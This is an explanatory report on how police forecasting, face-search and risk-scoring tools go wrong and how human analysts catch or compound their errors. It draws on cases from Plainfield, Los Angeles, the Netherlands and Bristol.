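# Errors in police decision-support tools and the human analysts who use them

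## What do these tools do, and where does the analyst come in?

Police decision-support tools are computer programs that help police decide where to patrol, whom to investigate and whom to protect. In most forces a person reads the output before anyone acts on it, so a software error usually causes harm only if that person doesn't catch it. The methods are older than the current interest in artificial intelligence (AI). *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) traces tools for assessing offenders back to actuarial models of the 1920s and 1930s. Police have also used statistics and maps to forecast crime levels for decades. The newer tools draw on far more data and are used to answer a wider range of questions.

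### Forecasts and answers

A forecasting system estimates the chance of a future event at a place or involving a person. A common example is software that maps burglary risk. It divides the district into small squares, uses the dates and addresses of past burglaries to estimate the risk in each one, and marks the squares with the highest estimated risk for the coming days. Officers in a patrol car then spend part of their shift there.

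A query-response system answers a question about something that already exists or has happened. For example, a detective with a still from a shop's camera can run a face search, in which software compares the face with custody photographs and returns a candidate list, a ranked set of possible matches. UK police run more than 25,000 of these "retrospective" searches a month, according to the New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). Number-plate checks and chatbots that answer questions about past events are also query-response systems. But a chatbot generates a statistically likely reply rather than retrieving a fact from a database, as University of Virginia researchers Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson point out in Salon (2026).

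Other authors classify these tools differently, and the word "predictive" causes some confusion. In *Predictive Policing* (2013), a guide from the research institute RAND, Perry, McInnis and colleagues use it for methods that forecast crimes, offenders and victims, and also for methods that identify who committed a past crime. This report classes a tool that names a suspect for last week's robbery as a query-response system, because the robbery has already happened. In *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (2025), Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues sort tools by what the software does with its input: analysis (matching a face, transcribing speech), synthesis (combining data sets to predict or profile) and generation (writing a summary). Synthesis includes most forecasting, but it also includes extracting the points a prosecutor must prove from a witness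 statement, which is not forecasting. Neither scheme sorts outputs by how easily someone could show them to be wrong, which is the most important property for a study of error.

### From output to consequence

An analyst, such as a crime analyst, face examiner or intelligence officer, reads the tool's output and decides whether to pass it on. The acting officer then stops, arrests or protects someone, or makes another decision, based on what the analyst passed on. The consequence falls on a member of the public, who may never learn that software played a part.

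With the burglary map, an analyst might look at the marked squares, drop one because the man who committed the burglaries there is already in prison, and send the rest to the shift sergeant. A constable then drives to a marked street and stops a teenager there. With the face search, an examiner compares the still with the highest-ranked photographs and forwards one name, and a detective arrests that person. Mistakes can happen at any of these steps. The examiner can also correct a mistake the software made, or make a new one by choosing the wrong face from a list that contained the right one.

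Many forecasts already reflect an analyst's judgement by the time a map appears on a screen. RAND's guide treats it as a myth that the computer will do everything, because people have to find and clean the data, choose the analysis, interpret the results, discard the erroneous ones and recommend what to do.

Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe the analyst's step in unusual detail in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*. They worked with the unit of the UK's National Crime Agency that looks for series of sexual offences by strangers, using a database of around 37,000 cases. The analyst gives the tool, LATIS, one offence, and it returns others ranked by the estimated probability that the same person committed them. Coloured cells show how much each of five features contributed to the ranking: similar behaviour, distance, time between the crimes, time of day and the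 victim's age. The analyst can also open a grid of the behaviours that two crimes share, which does not depend on the model's prediction.

Six analysts used the tool in 16 sessions while the researchers tracked their eye movements and mouse clicks. They used the predictions selectively and often checked them against the grid. This is roughly what one would hope for, but the conditions were favourable. The participants were volunteers from a specialist unit, and sessions typically lasted 75 to 120 minutes. The researchers had also made sure, without telling the participants, that at least one truly linked offence was among the 20 on the screen, so the study cannot show what an analyst does with a list with no linked offences.

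Sometimes the analyst and the acting officer are the same person. A constable who checks a number plate at the roadside reads the result and acts on it within about a minute. The constable must make any check on the output while also dealing with the driver and traffic.

### Why forecasts and answers go wrong differently

The answer to a query is already true or false when it appears. For example, the man in the still either is or isn't the man in the custody photograph. Often the evidence that would settle the matter already exists, perhaps in an employer's records or a phone's location history. Nobody may look for it, and in some cases nobody could find it, because many of the offenders whom crime-linkage units pursue leave no forensic trace. But an analyst with enough time can sometimes find out whether the answer is true before an officer makes an arrest.

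A single forecast usually can't be tested this way, for two reasons. One is that it gives a probability. Suppose the software puts the chance of a burglary in a certain square this week at 10%. Whether or not a burglary happens, that one result can't show whether 10% was the right estimate. To test such estimates, someone has to collect all the squares that were given a 10% chance and check whether about one in ten had a burglary.

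The other reason is that police act on the forecast, which may change the result. The National Institute of Justice's *The Pitfalls of Prediction* (2013) gives the extreme case. A model anticipates the time and place of a gang shooting almost perfectly, officers arrive in time, and the shooting never takes place. The officers then wonder why their commanders sent them there. Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, conclude more generally that when a forecast is unfulfilled, it is always possible either that the police prevented the event or that the forecast was wrong. They add that a force wants both to prevent crime and to show that its software works. Police action can also make a forecast look better than it was, because officers who spend more time in a marked street will record more offences there.

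Testing forecasts in bulk does not remove this second problem, because the forecasts as a whole may have influenced patrols. An evaluator needs a comparison with places or people that the police treated as they would have without the tool.

The analyst who receives a forecast can check what went into it. RAND's guide gives the example of a district where burglaries seem to peak between seven and eight in the morning, which may only be when shopkeepers arrive and discover what happened overnight. An analyst who knows this can correct the patrol plan without knowing whether next week's forecast will come true. Similarly, an analyst can check whether a risk score rests on another person's criminal record, even though the score itself is a probability.

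### Alerts and other cases in between

Live facial recognition is one of several common tools that fall between the burglary map and the face search. It repeats the face search for everyone who passes a camera, comparing each face with a watchlist, a stored set of faces that police are looking for. An alert is already right or wrong when it appears, and an officer can often find out which by asking for identification, although this means stopping the passer-by. If a force put someone on the watchlist because a risk score marked him as dangerous, the alert also depends on a forecast. The officer at the camera can check whether this is the right man but cannot check whether he belonged on the list.

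Other alerts flag people who fit a description. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* (2026) reports on software from Flock, a US company with about 120,000 cameras and number-plate readers. Police can have the software watch part of a city continuously until someone who fits a description appears, such as a "person wearing scrubs". The alert can match the description correctly and still point to the wrong person, since many people wear scrubs.

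Gunshot detection systems use microphones to pick up loud bangs and software to classify each one as gunfire or something else. Their output answers a query about an event a few seconds old, but it can be as hard to verify as a forecast. If officers arrive and find no cartridge case and no witness, they cannot easily tell whether the sound came from a firework or from a gunman who has left. Alerts from cameras that detect weapons are easier to check because the object is in plain view, but officers who expect a gun may check at gunpoint. This happened to a Baltimore student in 2025 after an alert about a bag of crisps.

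Forces can also connect tools, so that the output of one becomes the input of another. Taka and colleagues give the example of software that extracts hate-speech topics from text and passes them to a program that builds offender profiles. Someone reading the original text could have caught a false answer from the first tool, but the error is much harder to see once it is part of a risk estimate. Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026) warns that each stage in such a sequence may inherit and compound the errors of the stage before.

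### Counting the errors

A false positive is a wrong flag or match. A false negative is a real risk or true match that the tool misses. The base rate is the share of all cases the tool examines that involve the event or person sought. Precision is the share of flags or matches that are correct. People often confuse precision with overall accuracy, and an example with invented numbers shows how much they can differ.

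Suppose a police force uses a tool to assess 10,000 people, of whom 100 will commit a violent offence in the next year, a base rate of 1%. The tool flags half of the future offenders and 5% of everyone else.

| Invented example | Will offend | Will not offend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 495 (false positives) | 545 |
| Not flagged | 50 (false negatives) | 9,405 | 9,455 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

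Of the 545 people with a flag, 50 will offend, so the precision is 50 ÷ 545, or about 9%. Ten out of eleven flags are wrong, even though the tool wrongly flags only one harmless person in twenty. The reason is that there are 99 times as many harmless people as offenders, and a small share of a very large group outnumbers a large share of a small one. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of true cases that the tool flags and *f* the share of other cases that it flags:

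precision = *bs* ÷ (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If 1,000 of the 10,000 people had been future offenders, the same tool would have produced 500 correct flags and 450 wrong ones, a precision of about 53%. Precision measured in one population therefore does not apply to another where the predicted event is rarer.

The tool in the example classifies about 95% of the 10,000 people correctly. A program that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate but useless, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a tool when the event is rare. Whether a precision of 9% is good enough depends on how the force uses the flags. People with a flag are nine times as likely to offend as the average person in the group. That might justify offering them a place on a support programme, but it would be a terrible basis for an arrest. The example also assumes that someone knows who will offend. A real force does not, and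 its visits to the people with flags may change who offends.

Whoever configures the tool can trade one kind of error for the other. Most of these tools produce a score, and a vendor or an agency sets the threshold above which the score triggers an alert. As Lungu and Johnson explain in Salon, a low threshold catches more real dangers but raises more false alarms, a high threshold does the reverse, and the public rarely sees where the threshold is set. RAND's guide describes an extreme case for maps, in which an analyst who declares the whole city a risk area will capture every future robbery but tell officers nothing new.

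Base rates matter for searches as well as forecasts. Adensamer and Klausner give the example of a fingerprint system with an error rate of 0.1%. It would return about 1,000 false matches in a search of a million entries, and about 295,000 in a search of the 295 million people they expected a European border database to cover. Real systems use stricter thresholds and show only the top-ranked candidates, so examiners don't face that many matches. But a larger database is still more likely to contain a close lookalike, and a search can produce a plausible suspect even when the true offender is not in the database.

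A candidate list also has limited precision, because if a face search returns 20 different people, at least 19 are the wrong person. That does no harm as long as everyone who later uses the list treats it as a set of leads. The examiner's task includes rejecting all 20 if none of them match.

### What people do with an output

A tool has a human in the loop if a person must review its output before it takes effect. Adensamer and Klausner interpret European Union data-protection law for police as requiring this for decisions that significantly affect a person, such as a search. They also read it as requiring the reviewer to understand the output well enough to exert real control. Whether the review helps depends on how the reviewer treats the output.

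Automation bias means accepting a tool's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. It may grow as tools improve, because a reviewer who has seen a thousand correct answers has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Confirmation bias means giving more weight to information that supports what one already believes. The two can look identical to an observer. A detective who arrests the man at the top of a candidate list may have trusted the software, or may have suspected that man all along and welcomed the support. The remedies would differ, since a warning about the software's error rate might help a detective who trusted the software but do nothing for one who already suspected the man.

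Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a tool's output because a machine produced it, even when the machine does better than the person. The National Institute of Justice suggested in 2013 that this aversion helped explain the slow adoption of prediction software: "Perhaps we trust ourselves more than we trust machines."

An override is a person's decision to depart from the tool's output. It can correct an error or introduce one, so a high override rate does not by itself show that the human check is working. Corroboration is evidence that supports the same conclusion but does not depend on the tool's output. A second officer who agrees that the photograph selected by the software resembles the suspect adds very little corroboration, because the software selected it for that resemblance. A bank record that places the suspect in the shop would count as corroboration.

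### What police use in 2026

England and Wales have the fullest public record, although it is far from complete. Individual chief officers decide when and how their forces use AI, according to *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a Home Office factsheet. Its list of high-potential uses includes facial recognition, number-plate recognition, sorting digital evidence, summarising case files, transcription, translation and triaging non-emergency calls. Forces also use crime forecasting, which is not on that list. RUSI's *Police.AI* (2026), which draws on research by the Police Foundation, mentions forecasts of demand and the management of domestic abuse risk. *Will AI tools make better police officers?* (Karanasios, 2026) reports that the government also plans to deploy a national crime-mapping system by 2030.

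The most systematic count comes from PROBabLE Futures, a research project led by Northumbria University that includes Taka and colleagues. The university reported in June 2026 that the project had identified 70 tools across policing, prosecution, courts, prisons and probation, of which 27 were in live use. Commercial vendors supplied just over half. Statewatch's *England and Wales* (2026) breaks the 70 down by capability: 41 can perform analysis, 19 synthesis and 28 generation, and some do more than one of these. Forecasting falls almost entirely under synthesis, so tools that recognise, search, transcribe or write appear to far outnumber those that forecast. The count draws on published material and interviews with people who agreed to talk, and Taka and colleagues say it is not exhaustive. It also counts tools rather than uses, so a face-search system used for thousands of searches a month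 counts the same as a small pilot.

Figures on use are scarcer. The New Statesman reports that police in London arrested more than 1,300 suspects with the help of live facial recognition between January 2024 and September 2025. It also gives figures that Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective, obtained through a freedom of information request. In the year to March 2025, the force identified unknown suspects in 10,431 images. Facial recognition software accounted for 2,126 of these identifications, about a fifth, and people made the rest. Neville founded the force's unit of officers with exceptional memories for faces and has a stake in the comparison, but judging by these figures, face search still seems to have been the less common way to identify a suspect from an image.

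About 40% of the mapped tools use generative AI for at least one task, Taka told Statewatch. PoliceAI, a national centre, began work in April 2026. Its first-year priorities include case-file assistants and what the factsheet calls "full exploration" of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

No comparable count exists for the United States. Lungu and Johnson say that dozens of cities use AI policing tools and that no public registry tracks them all. PoliceAI has promised a public registry for England and Wales. The first version is due in autumn 2026, according to Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026), and is expected to cover each tool's purpose and risks, subject to freedom of information exemptions, according to the factsheet. The record that Taka and colleagues keep for each tool has fields for its purpose, users, developer and stage of deployment, but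 none for how often it is wrong.

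## What happens when a forecast about a place is wrong?

A wrong forecast about a place sends officers to a street where no crime was going to happen, and may keep them away from a street where one was. People on the first street may face stops they would otherwise have avoided, while someone on the second becomes a victim. A slower harm follows when officers record what they find on the first street and those records make next month's forecast worse. These harms depend on officers following the forecast, and in one of the best-documented cases they hardly did.

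### From crime reports to a map

*Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes how one forecasting system turned crime reports into patrol maps. When police in Los Angeles entered a burglary in their records system, software copied its date, time, type and address to a server and converted the address into map coordinates. The server split each police division into squares of 150 by 150 metres, about the size of a city block. At four each morning, it scored every square for each shift and marked the 20 highest-scoring squares as boxes on a map. Officers received printed copies at roll call.

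The score has two parts. One is a background rate, estimated from the past 365 days of crime, which picks out places that always have a lot of it. The other is a temporary increase after each new crime, because a burglary is often followed by others nearby. The model comes from the study of earthquakes, where each shock raises the chance of aftershocks for a while. For a given square, the expected number of crimes per day is:

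λ = μ + Σ θω e^(−ωt)

Here μ is the background rate, the sum runs over the past crimes in the square, and *t* is the number of days since each crime. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω controls how quickly the effect fades.

As an invented example, suppose θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. One square has a background rate of 0.030 crimes a day and no recent crime. A quieter square has a background rate of 0.008, but had one burglary yesterday and another the day before. Those two crimes add about 0.018 and 0.016, raising the quieter square's rate to 0.042, above the busier square's. If nothing more happens there for a month, its rate falls to about 0.010.

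At its peak, the quieter square has only about a 4% chance of a crime that day, so most boxes would have no crime even if every estimate were right.

Real mistakes often start with the data. It doesn't include burglaries that nobody reported, and the software can easily put a reported one in the wrong square when the squares are this small. Journalists who mapped crime reports from a New Jersey city for The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) found that Google's address tool often returned coordinates hundreds or thousands of feet from those of other services. They had to check hundreds of addresses by hand. The Los Angeles system also used Google's tool, and did so automatically.

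### What analysts do with the map

In Los Angeles, officers received the boxes just as the software had drawn them. Other forces put an analyst between the software and the officers, and the Dutch police are the best-studied example. They introduced their Crime Anticipation System in 2013 and extended it to nearly all of the country's 168 police stations. *Hotspots and Blind Spots*, by Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, describes how the system led to a new job, the "intelligence officer". Intelligence officers were supposed to help their colleagues interpret the output, but they became increasingly influential and began to steer what the police did.

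*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* describes the same research group's 31-month study of the intelligence officers. The officers had to translate the predictions for police managers, although the algorithm was opaque. At first they mostly passed the predictions on. Later they interpreted them, and eventually they selected what managers would see.

It is hard to say whose error a wasted patrol is, because many people influence the forecast and how it is used. Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman (2020), in *Predictive policing ontcijferd* ("Predictive policing deciphered"), trace these influences from the data scientist who designs the algorithm to the officers on the street, who may not take the predictions seriously. Turning a prediction into action sometimes took months and also drew on the local knowledge of police managers and the municipality. An evaluation of the Dutch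 system would therefore measure the software and all these people together.

An intelligence officer who drops a box from a forecast because it doesn't fit what they believe about the district may discard a correct warning. The force would notice this only if it kept a list of the boxes it dropped and later checked what had happened there.

In Germany, operators do a similar job for PRECOBS, reviewing each alert before it goes to patrols. PRECOBS forecasts burglaries on the basis that one break-in tends to be followed by others nearby. Its operators have one advantage over the Dutch intelligence officers, because they can look up the recent burglary that triggered each alert. If the "burglary" was actually a former partner collecting belongings, there is little reason to expect more break-ins nearby.

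The best available test suggests that software predicts where crime will occur better than experienced analysts do. Mohler and colleagues had analysts and the algorithm each choose 20 boxes per shift, in two divisions of Kent Police in England and one in Los Angeles. They compared how much crime fell inside the boxes when officers had not received them, so that patrols could not affect the result. The algorithm's boxes captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts' did. Only 9% to 14% of the boxes overlapped.

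The results call for caution because some of the authors belonged to the founding team of the company that sold such forecasts under the name PredPol and later renamed itself Geolitica, and because the test involved only one analyst in each force. The test also compared the analyst with the algorithm, so it didn't cover the Dutch and German arrangement, in which a person edits the algorithm's output. That arrangement might do better or worse than either alone.

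### Checking the boxes in Plainfield

Geolitica's forecasts did much worse in a later test. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports on 23,631 forecasts that the company made for Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, between February and December 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime of the predicted type.

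The journalists counted a match if someone reported a crime of the right type inside the box during the police shift of just over 11 hours that the forecast covered. They enlarged the boxes from about 500 feet a side to 600 to allow for imprecise addresses. This change favoured the software. They also left out 129 boxes that officers had visited, since a patrol might have prevented the predicted crime.

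| Predicted type | Forecasts (boxes without patrols) | Share of forecasts that matched | Reported crimes of this type | Of these, inside a matching box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 139 | 20 |
| Burglary | about 10,100 | 0.1% | 116 | 8 |
| All predicted types | 23,631 | under 0.5% | 336 | 34 |

The success rate measures precision, and the number of forecasts would have kept it low however good the software was. Plainfield had 116 reported burglaries and more than 10,000 burglary forecasts. Even if every burglary had matched exactly one forecast, the success rate would have been only about 1%.

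The last column is more informative because it shows that the boxes missed 302 of 336 crimes. Judging the 34 they caught requires knowing how many a simpler method would have caught with the same number of boxes. The Markup judged that Geolitica did slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map". A rough calculation suggests that this is fair for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault. Plainfield covers about six square miles, and the boxes for robbery and assault covered about 2% of it at any moment. Boxes placed at random would have caught about three of the 139 robberies and assaults, compared with Geolitica's 20. For burglary, random boxes would have caught about four, compared with Geolitica's eight.

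Police don't patrol at random, so outperforming random predictions is a low standard. Crime is heavily concentrated, and The Markup cites a Seattle study in which half of all reported incidents over 14 years occurred on 4.5% of the city's blocks. A fair test would compare the software's predictions with those from an analyst, or from a map of last year's crimes, using the same number of boxes for the same shifts. Nobody made this comparison in Plainfield. In Elgin, Illinois, which dropped the software, police chief Ana Lalley wrote in a 2019 thesis that many officers believed their own training and experience led them to similar predictions.

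Reported crimes are an imperfect measure of whether a forecast was right. Some of the "empty" boxes probably contained crimes that nobody reported. Plainfield also recorded only the most serious offence in each incident, so a burglary that ended in a killing would count as a murder, and the burglary forecast would count as wrong. Correcting for these gaps might raise the success rate somewhat, but it would still be poor unless a very large amount of crime went unrecorded.

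These wrong forecasts apparently had very little effect. Plainfield officials told The Markup that they never used the system to direct patrols and that the 129 visits were coincidences. "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all," said Captain David Guarino. The main loss was the subscription, which cost $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension. A former sergeant gave a different account on Geolitica's website, where he described training more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. Guarino couldn't explain the claim, and the patrol records support his account.

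The department's lack of interest also makes the Plainfield data useful, because patrols had almost no chance to prevent the predicted crimes. The result may not apply to other cities. When Elgin complained, the company warned that its software might not work well in communities with little crime. Los Angeles was a very different customer, with about a thousand forecasts a day. Geolitica was due to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detection, hired its engineers but said it had not bought the prediction code.

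When officers follow a wrong forecast, they can harm people as well as waste time. "If you send the police somewhere, bad things could happen there," the criminologist David Weisburd told The Markup. The article cites research in which Black and Latino boys whom police had stopped later showed more distress and more delinquent behaviour. Such harm is hard to trace to a particular box, however. The Markup asked the other 37 police departments whose forecasts it held whether any arrest had come directly from a forecast, and none could name one. An officer who stops someone in a box normally records what the person did and doesn't need to mention the map.

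### Did patrols follow the forecasts, and did crime fall?

Field trials can show whether officers go where the map sends them and whether going there makes any difference. Mohler and colleagues ran a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day an analyst and the algorithm each produced a map, and a random draw decided which one officers received for the next 24 hours. The two kinds of map looked alike, and neither officers nor their commanders knew there were two. Officers were told to use their spare time to "get in the box" and police what they saw, and the car's call log recorded how long they stayed.

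Over 510 days of testing, every additional 1,000 minutes of patrol in the algorithm's boxes was associated with an average of 7.4% less crime, according to CrimeSolutions, the US Department of Justice's database of evaluated programmes. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Hot Spot Police Patrolling with Predictive Models vs. Crime Analysts* reports the difference as 4.3 fewer crimes a week at average patrol levels. The estimated effect in the analysts' boxes was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

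This is encouraging for the software, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. CrimeSolutions presents the 7.4% as a reduction compared with the analysts' patrols. The paper's summary instead reports that patrols had a detectable effect with one map but not with the other. This can happen even when the difference between the maps is small enough to be due to chance. Also, the random draw decided which map officers received, but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers have less spare time on days with a lot of crime, so part of the link between patrol time and crime could come from crime affecting patrol time.

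The police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran a trial in 2012 that Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood evaluated for RAND. Three districts received maps of block-sized areas with a high predicted risk of property crime, along with overtime money for special operations there. Three control districts also received overtime money but sent officers to places with recent property crime. The trial therefore compared forecasts with ordinary hot-spot maps, a comparison missing in Plainfield. The forecasts came out monthly and drew on past property crime, juvenile arrest records and calls about disorder, according to *Micro Places*, a summary from the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy.

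*Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment, Final Report* (2014) found that all three districts with forecasts used the prediction model as intended, but it found no statistical evidence that crime fell further there than in the control districts. RAND's evaluators suggested that the programme may not have worked, the trial may have been too small to detect an effect, or officers may not have carried out the prevention work properly. The plan also called for prevention work in the forecast areas, and the two commands involved did this differently. The evaluators also described the predictions as "actionable (but not truly predictive)", which suggests that they gave officers places to go but little more information than an ordinary crime map.

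The Shreveport trial covered six districts over seven months, which seems too little to show whether place-based forecasting works, though the trial is sometimes cited as evidence that it fails. The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* recommends that later trials give both groups the same tactics and the same amount of effort, and check whether the forecast map and the hot-spot map send officers to different places. If both maps send officers to the same places, the trial can't show whether one works better than the other.

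The small size of the boxes was also a problem in a randomised trial in Philadelphia, even though the city had a higher property crime rate than Los Angeles or Chicago. Few crimes would have happened in any one box with or without a patrol, so there was little crime for a patrol to reduce. Officers there had doubts about the predictions, although some said the technology deepened their own knowledge of the job.

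On present evidence, the Los Angeles algorithm chose better boxes than the analysts did, and patrols in those boxes may have prevented some crime. But there is no good evidence that a police force already using hot-spot maps would reduce crime by switching to forecasts.

### When patrols produce the data

Forecasts can also become wrong together, rather than one at a time, if officers find crime mainly where the software sends them and the software then learns from what they find. Kristian Lum and William Isaac described this mechanism in a 2016 article, which Lum summarised in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a post for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. In the article, as the AI Incident Database reproduces it, they wrote that "selection bias meets confirmation bias". Police records reflect where officers have looked as well as where crime occurs, so a model trained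 on them sends officers back to the same areas. Officers observe offences there, and those offences enter the next day's data.

An invented example shows how fast this can happen. Two districts, A and B, have the same amount of drug possession, an offence police mostly discover themselves. Of the force's ten patrols, two always stay in each district, and the other six go to whichever district has more offences on record. Each patrol records two offences a week. By chance, A starts with 11 offences on record and B with 9.

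| Week | Patrols in A and B | New records in A and B | Total records in A and B | A's share of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 11 and 9 | 55% |
| 1 | 8 and 2 | 16 and 4 | 27 and 13 | 68% |
| 2 | 8 and 2 | 16 and 4 | 43 and 17 | 72% |
| 3 | 8 and 2 | 16 and 4 | 59 and 21 | 74% |
| 10 | 8 and 2 | 16 and 4 | 171 and 49 | 78% |

A's true share of crime is 50% throughout, but a chance gap of two offences has produced a record in which A appears to have more than three times as much crime as B. The forecast also looks successful, because officers find four times as many offences in A as in B every week.

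The outcome depends heavily on how the force allocates patrols. If it divided all ten in proportion to past records, A's share would stay at about 55% on average, so the initial error would persist but not grow. A simple correction is to divide each district's new records by its number of patrols. This gives two offences per patrol in both districts, which shows that they are the same.

Developers can fairly reply that their software doesn't forecast drug possession. The original developer of HunchLab, another place-based system, said that its models covered property and violent crime and learned from victims' reports. A householder who comes home to a broken window will usually call the police whether or not a patrol car is in the street. If all the offences in the example were burglaries that victims reported, extra patrols in A would add no records, so there would be no loop. Akpinar,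 De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, accept that earlier research on feedback loops has limited implications for such models.

Another source of error is that victims in some places report more crime than victims in others. The Markup notes that in one annual US survey, only 41% of violent crime victims had told the police, and Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report than white and better-off ones. A map trained on these reports would tend to exaggerate crime in the neighbourhoods where people call the police most. Residents there could get help that they asked for, or more stops than they wanted, while victims elsewhere get less protection than they need. All of this can happen without a feedback loop.

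Another reply is that patrols deter crime. If officers in A prevent burglaries there, A's records will fall, the forecast will move elsewhere and the loop will correct itself. Simulations often leave out deterrence. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which models Baltimore, lists this omission among its limitations. It also assumes that detection depends only on the number of officers, although officers in a marked box may be more alert and so find more per hour. Leaving out deterrence probably makes the loop look stronger than it is, and leaving out alertness probably makes it look weaker, so it is hard to know how far to trust the result.

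Arrest records from the Los Angeles trial provide some evidence on whether forecasts lead officers to find crime wherever they go. Total arrests in each division fell or stayed the same on days when officers used the algorithm's map, whereas they should have risen if forecasts had this effect. Officers made more arrests inside the algorithm's boxes than inside the analysts' boxes, but more crime occurred there too, and the number of arrests per crime was lower or unchanged.

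This counts against the strongest version of the feedback argument, at least for burglary and car crime. The long-term version remains largely untested, because the trial lasted months and the loop might take years to develop. The adjustment for crime relies on recorded crime, so it can't reveal an error that affects both crime records and arrests. Adding drug offences to the force's training data would be enough for the original argument to apply in full.

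An analyst or commander could in principle interrupt the loop by correcting for how crimes come to be recorded. Suppose one neighbourhood has 40 reported crimes and its residents report 80% of what happens to them, while another has 30 reported crimes and its residents report only 30%. The first has had about 50 crimes and the second about 100, so the second needs the patrol more even though it has fewer reports. Economists call the failure to make this adjustment selection neglect. In theory it can produce a feedback loop without any software, because officers who take their own records at face value will come to believe that the people they police most commit the most crime. There is very little direct evidence on whether officers make this adjustment in practice.

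Most would lack the figures to do it properly. Reporting rates come from surveys that rarely cover a single neighbourhood. Patrol records should be easier to obtain, since cars already log their positions or radio them in. But when The Markup asked 38 police departments for records of when officers had visited the predicted boxes, only Plainfield supplied more than a couple of days' worth. Most of the others replied that they didn't have the data or that it wasn't public.

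## What happens when a risk score about a person is wrong?

A wrong risk score stays with one person, who often doesn't know it exists, whereas a wrong forecast about a place affects whoever is there. If the score is too high, police may watch, visit or stop someone who would never have offended. If it is too low, a victim may go without protection. Which error does more harm depends on what the score is for.

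| What the score estimates | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Whether someone will offend | Police attention or coercion for a person who would not have offended | A crime by someone the police were not watching |
| Whether someone will become a victim | Time spent protecting a person who was not in danger | Too little protection for a person who was |

A police force that uses scores to offer protection can reasonably accept many false positives to miss fewer victims. The same threshold would be hard to defend if a high score led to an arrest. The two uses can overlap. In the English city of Bristol, social workers used risk models to find children who needed help, and police used the same models to look for people who might exploit those children.

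### How Bristol's scores for children went wrong

*Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, Wilding and Burgess's 2026 investigation for Liberty Investigates and WIRED, describes how Avon and Somerset Police built at least 23 risk models, including ones that estimated who would commit burglary, fail to turn up in court, go missing or suffer domestic abuse. The force began this work under pressure. In 2014 its budget had shrunk, its chief constable was suspended, and an official report had criticised its protection of some domestic abuse victims. Its head of performance responded, "We believe predictive analytics is the solution."

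Two of the models scored children using the Think Family Database, which the force and Bristol City Council launched in 2016. It holds records on about 475,000 current and former residents, according to The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects*. The records cover police intelligence, housing status, mental health and free school meals. The team that ran the database didn't ask residents for consent, because the law allows public bodies to share data when they need it to protect children.

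The first model estimated a child's risk of sexual exploitation. Barnardo's, a children's charity, supplied anonymised data on about 1,000 children known to have suffered sexual abuse, and the model searched for children with similar characteristics. Persistent absence from school, going missing and mental health concerns raised the score. The model also searched for social connections to likely victims or perpetrators of exploitation. The second model, introduced in 2019, estimated the risk of criminal exploitation and used information such as rent arrears and housing support. Researchers at Cardiff University had warned in 2018 that such variables could act as proxies for poverty.

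At first, the main complaint was that the scores added little to what people already knew. Gary Davies, a former police chief superintendent who led the joint team, recalls that most of the children with the highest scores already had social workers or family workers.

The police then wanted to score children across all five council areas in their territory, but data-sharing talks with the other councils stalled. To treat every area alike, they stopped using Bristol's council data and relied on their own. Police records show who has committed or suffered a recorded crime, but they lack most of the information about school, housing and family that the models had depended on. A child who had stopped attending school but had never come to police attention would now look much like a child with no problems. These were also the children whose scores might have given social workers new information.

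Staff soon noticed problems with the results. One complained by email that people who had suffered a sexual offence in the past month scored lower than burglars. Others said that children they expected to see were missing. Social Finance, a non-profit organisation, reviewed the project in 2023 for Bristol and for neighbouring Somerset, which was planning a similar system. The reviewers found that the database was useful to child protection staff but called the risk scores its "weakest element".

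One member of staff told the reviewers about working through a list of 30 names, emailing people and checking the details, as an analyst is supposed to do. This took so much time that the worker mostly stopped doing it. Checking a wrong name takes as much work as checking a right one, so when a list is inaccurate, most of the effort produces nothing and giving up is understandable. It isn't clear what the worker did with the names afterwards. Passing them on unchecked would have been worse than ignoring them, even though ignoring them would have made the list useless.

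By June 2023 the council had stopped using both models, which staff had described as "not fit for operational use".

### Did the scores affect what happened to children?

Davies says any impact was minimal, because his staff "didn't understand it and they didn't value it". Christine Townsend, who chairs the council's children's committee, says analytics never replaced professional judgement. If they are right, the errors mostly wasted time. Some staff comments to the reviewers support this. One said they wouldn't mention a score in a meeting because they weren't confident it was accurate, and another felt uncomfortable using the scores to guide their work.

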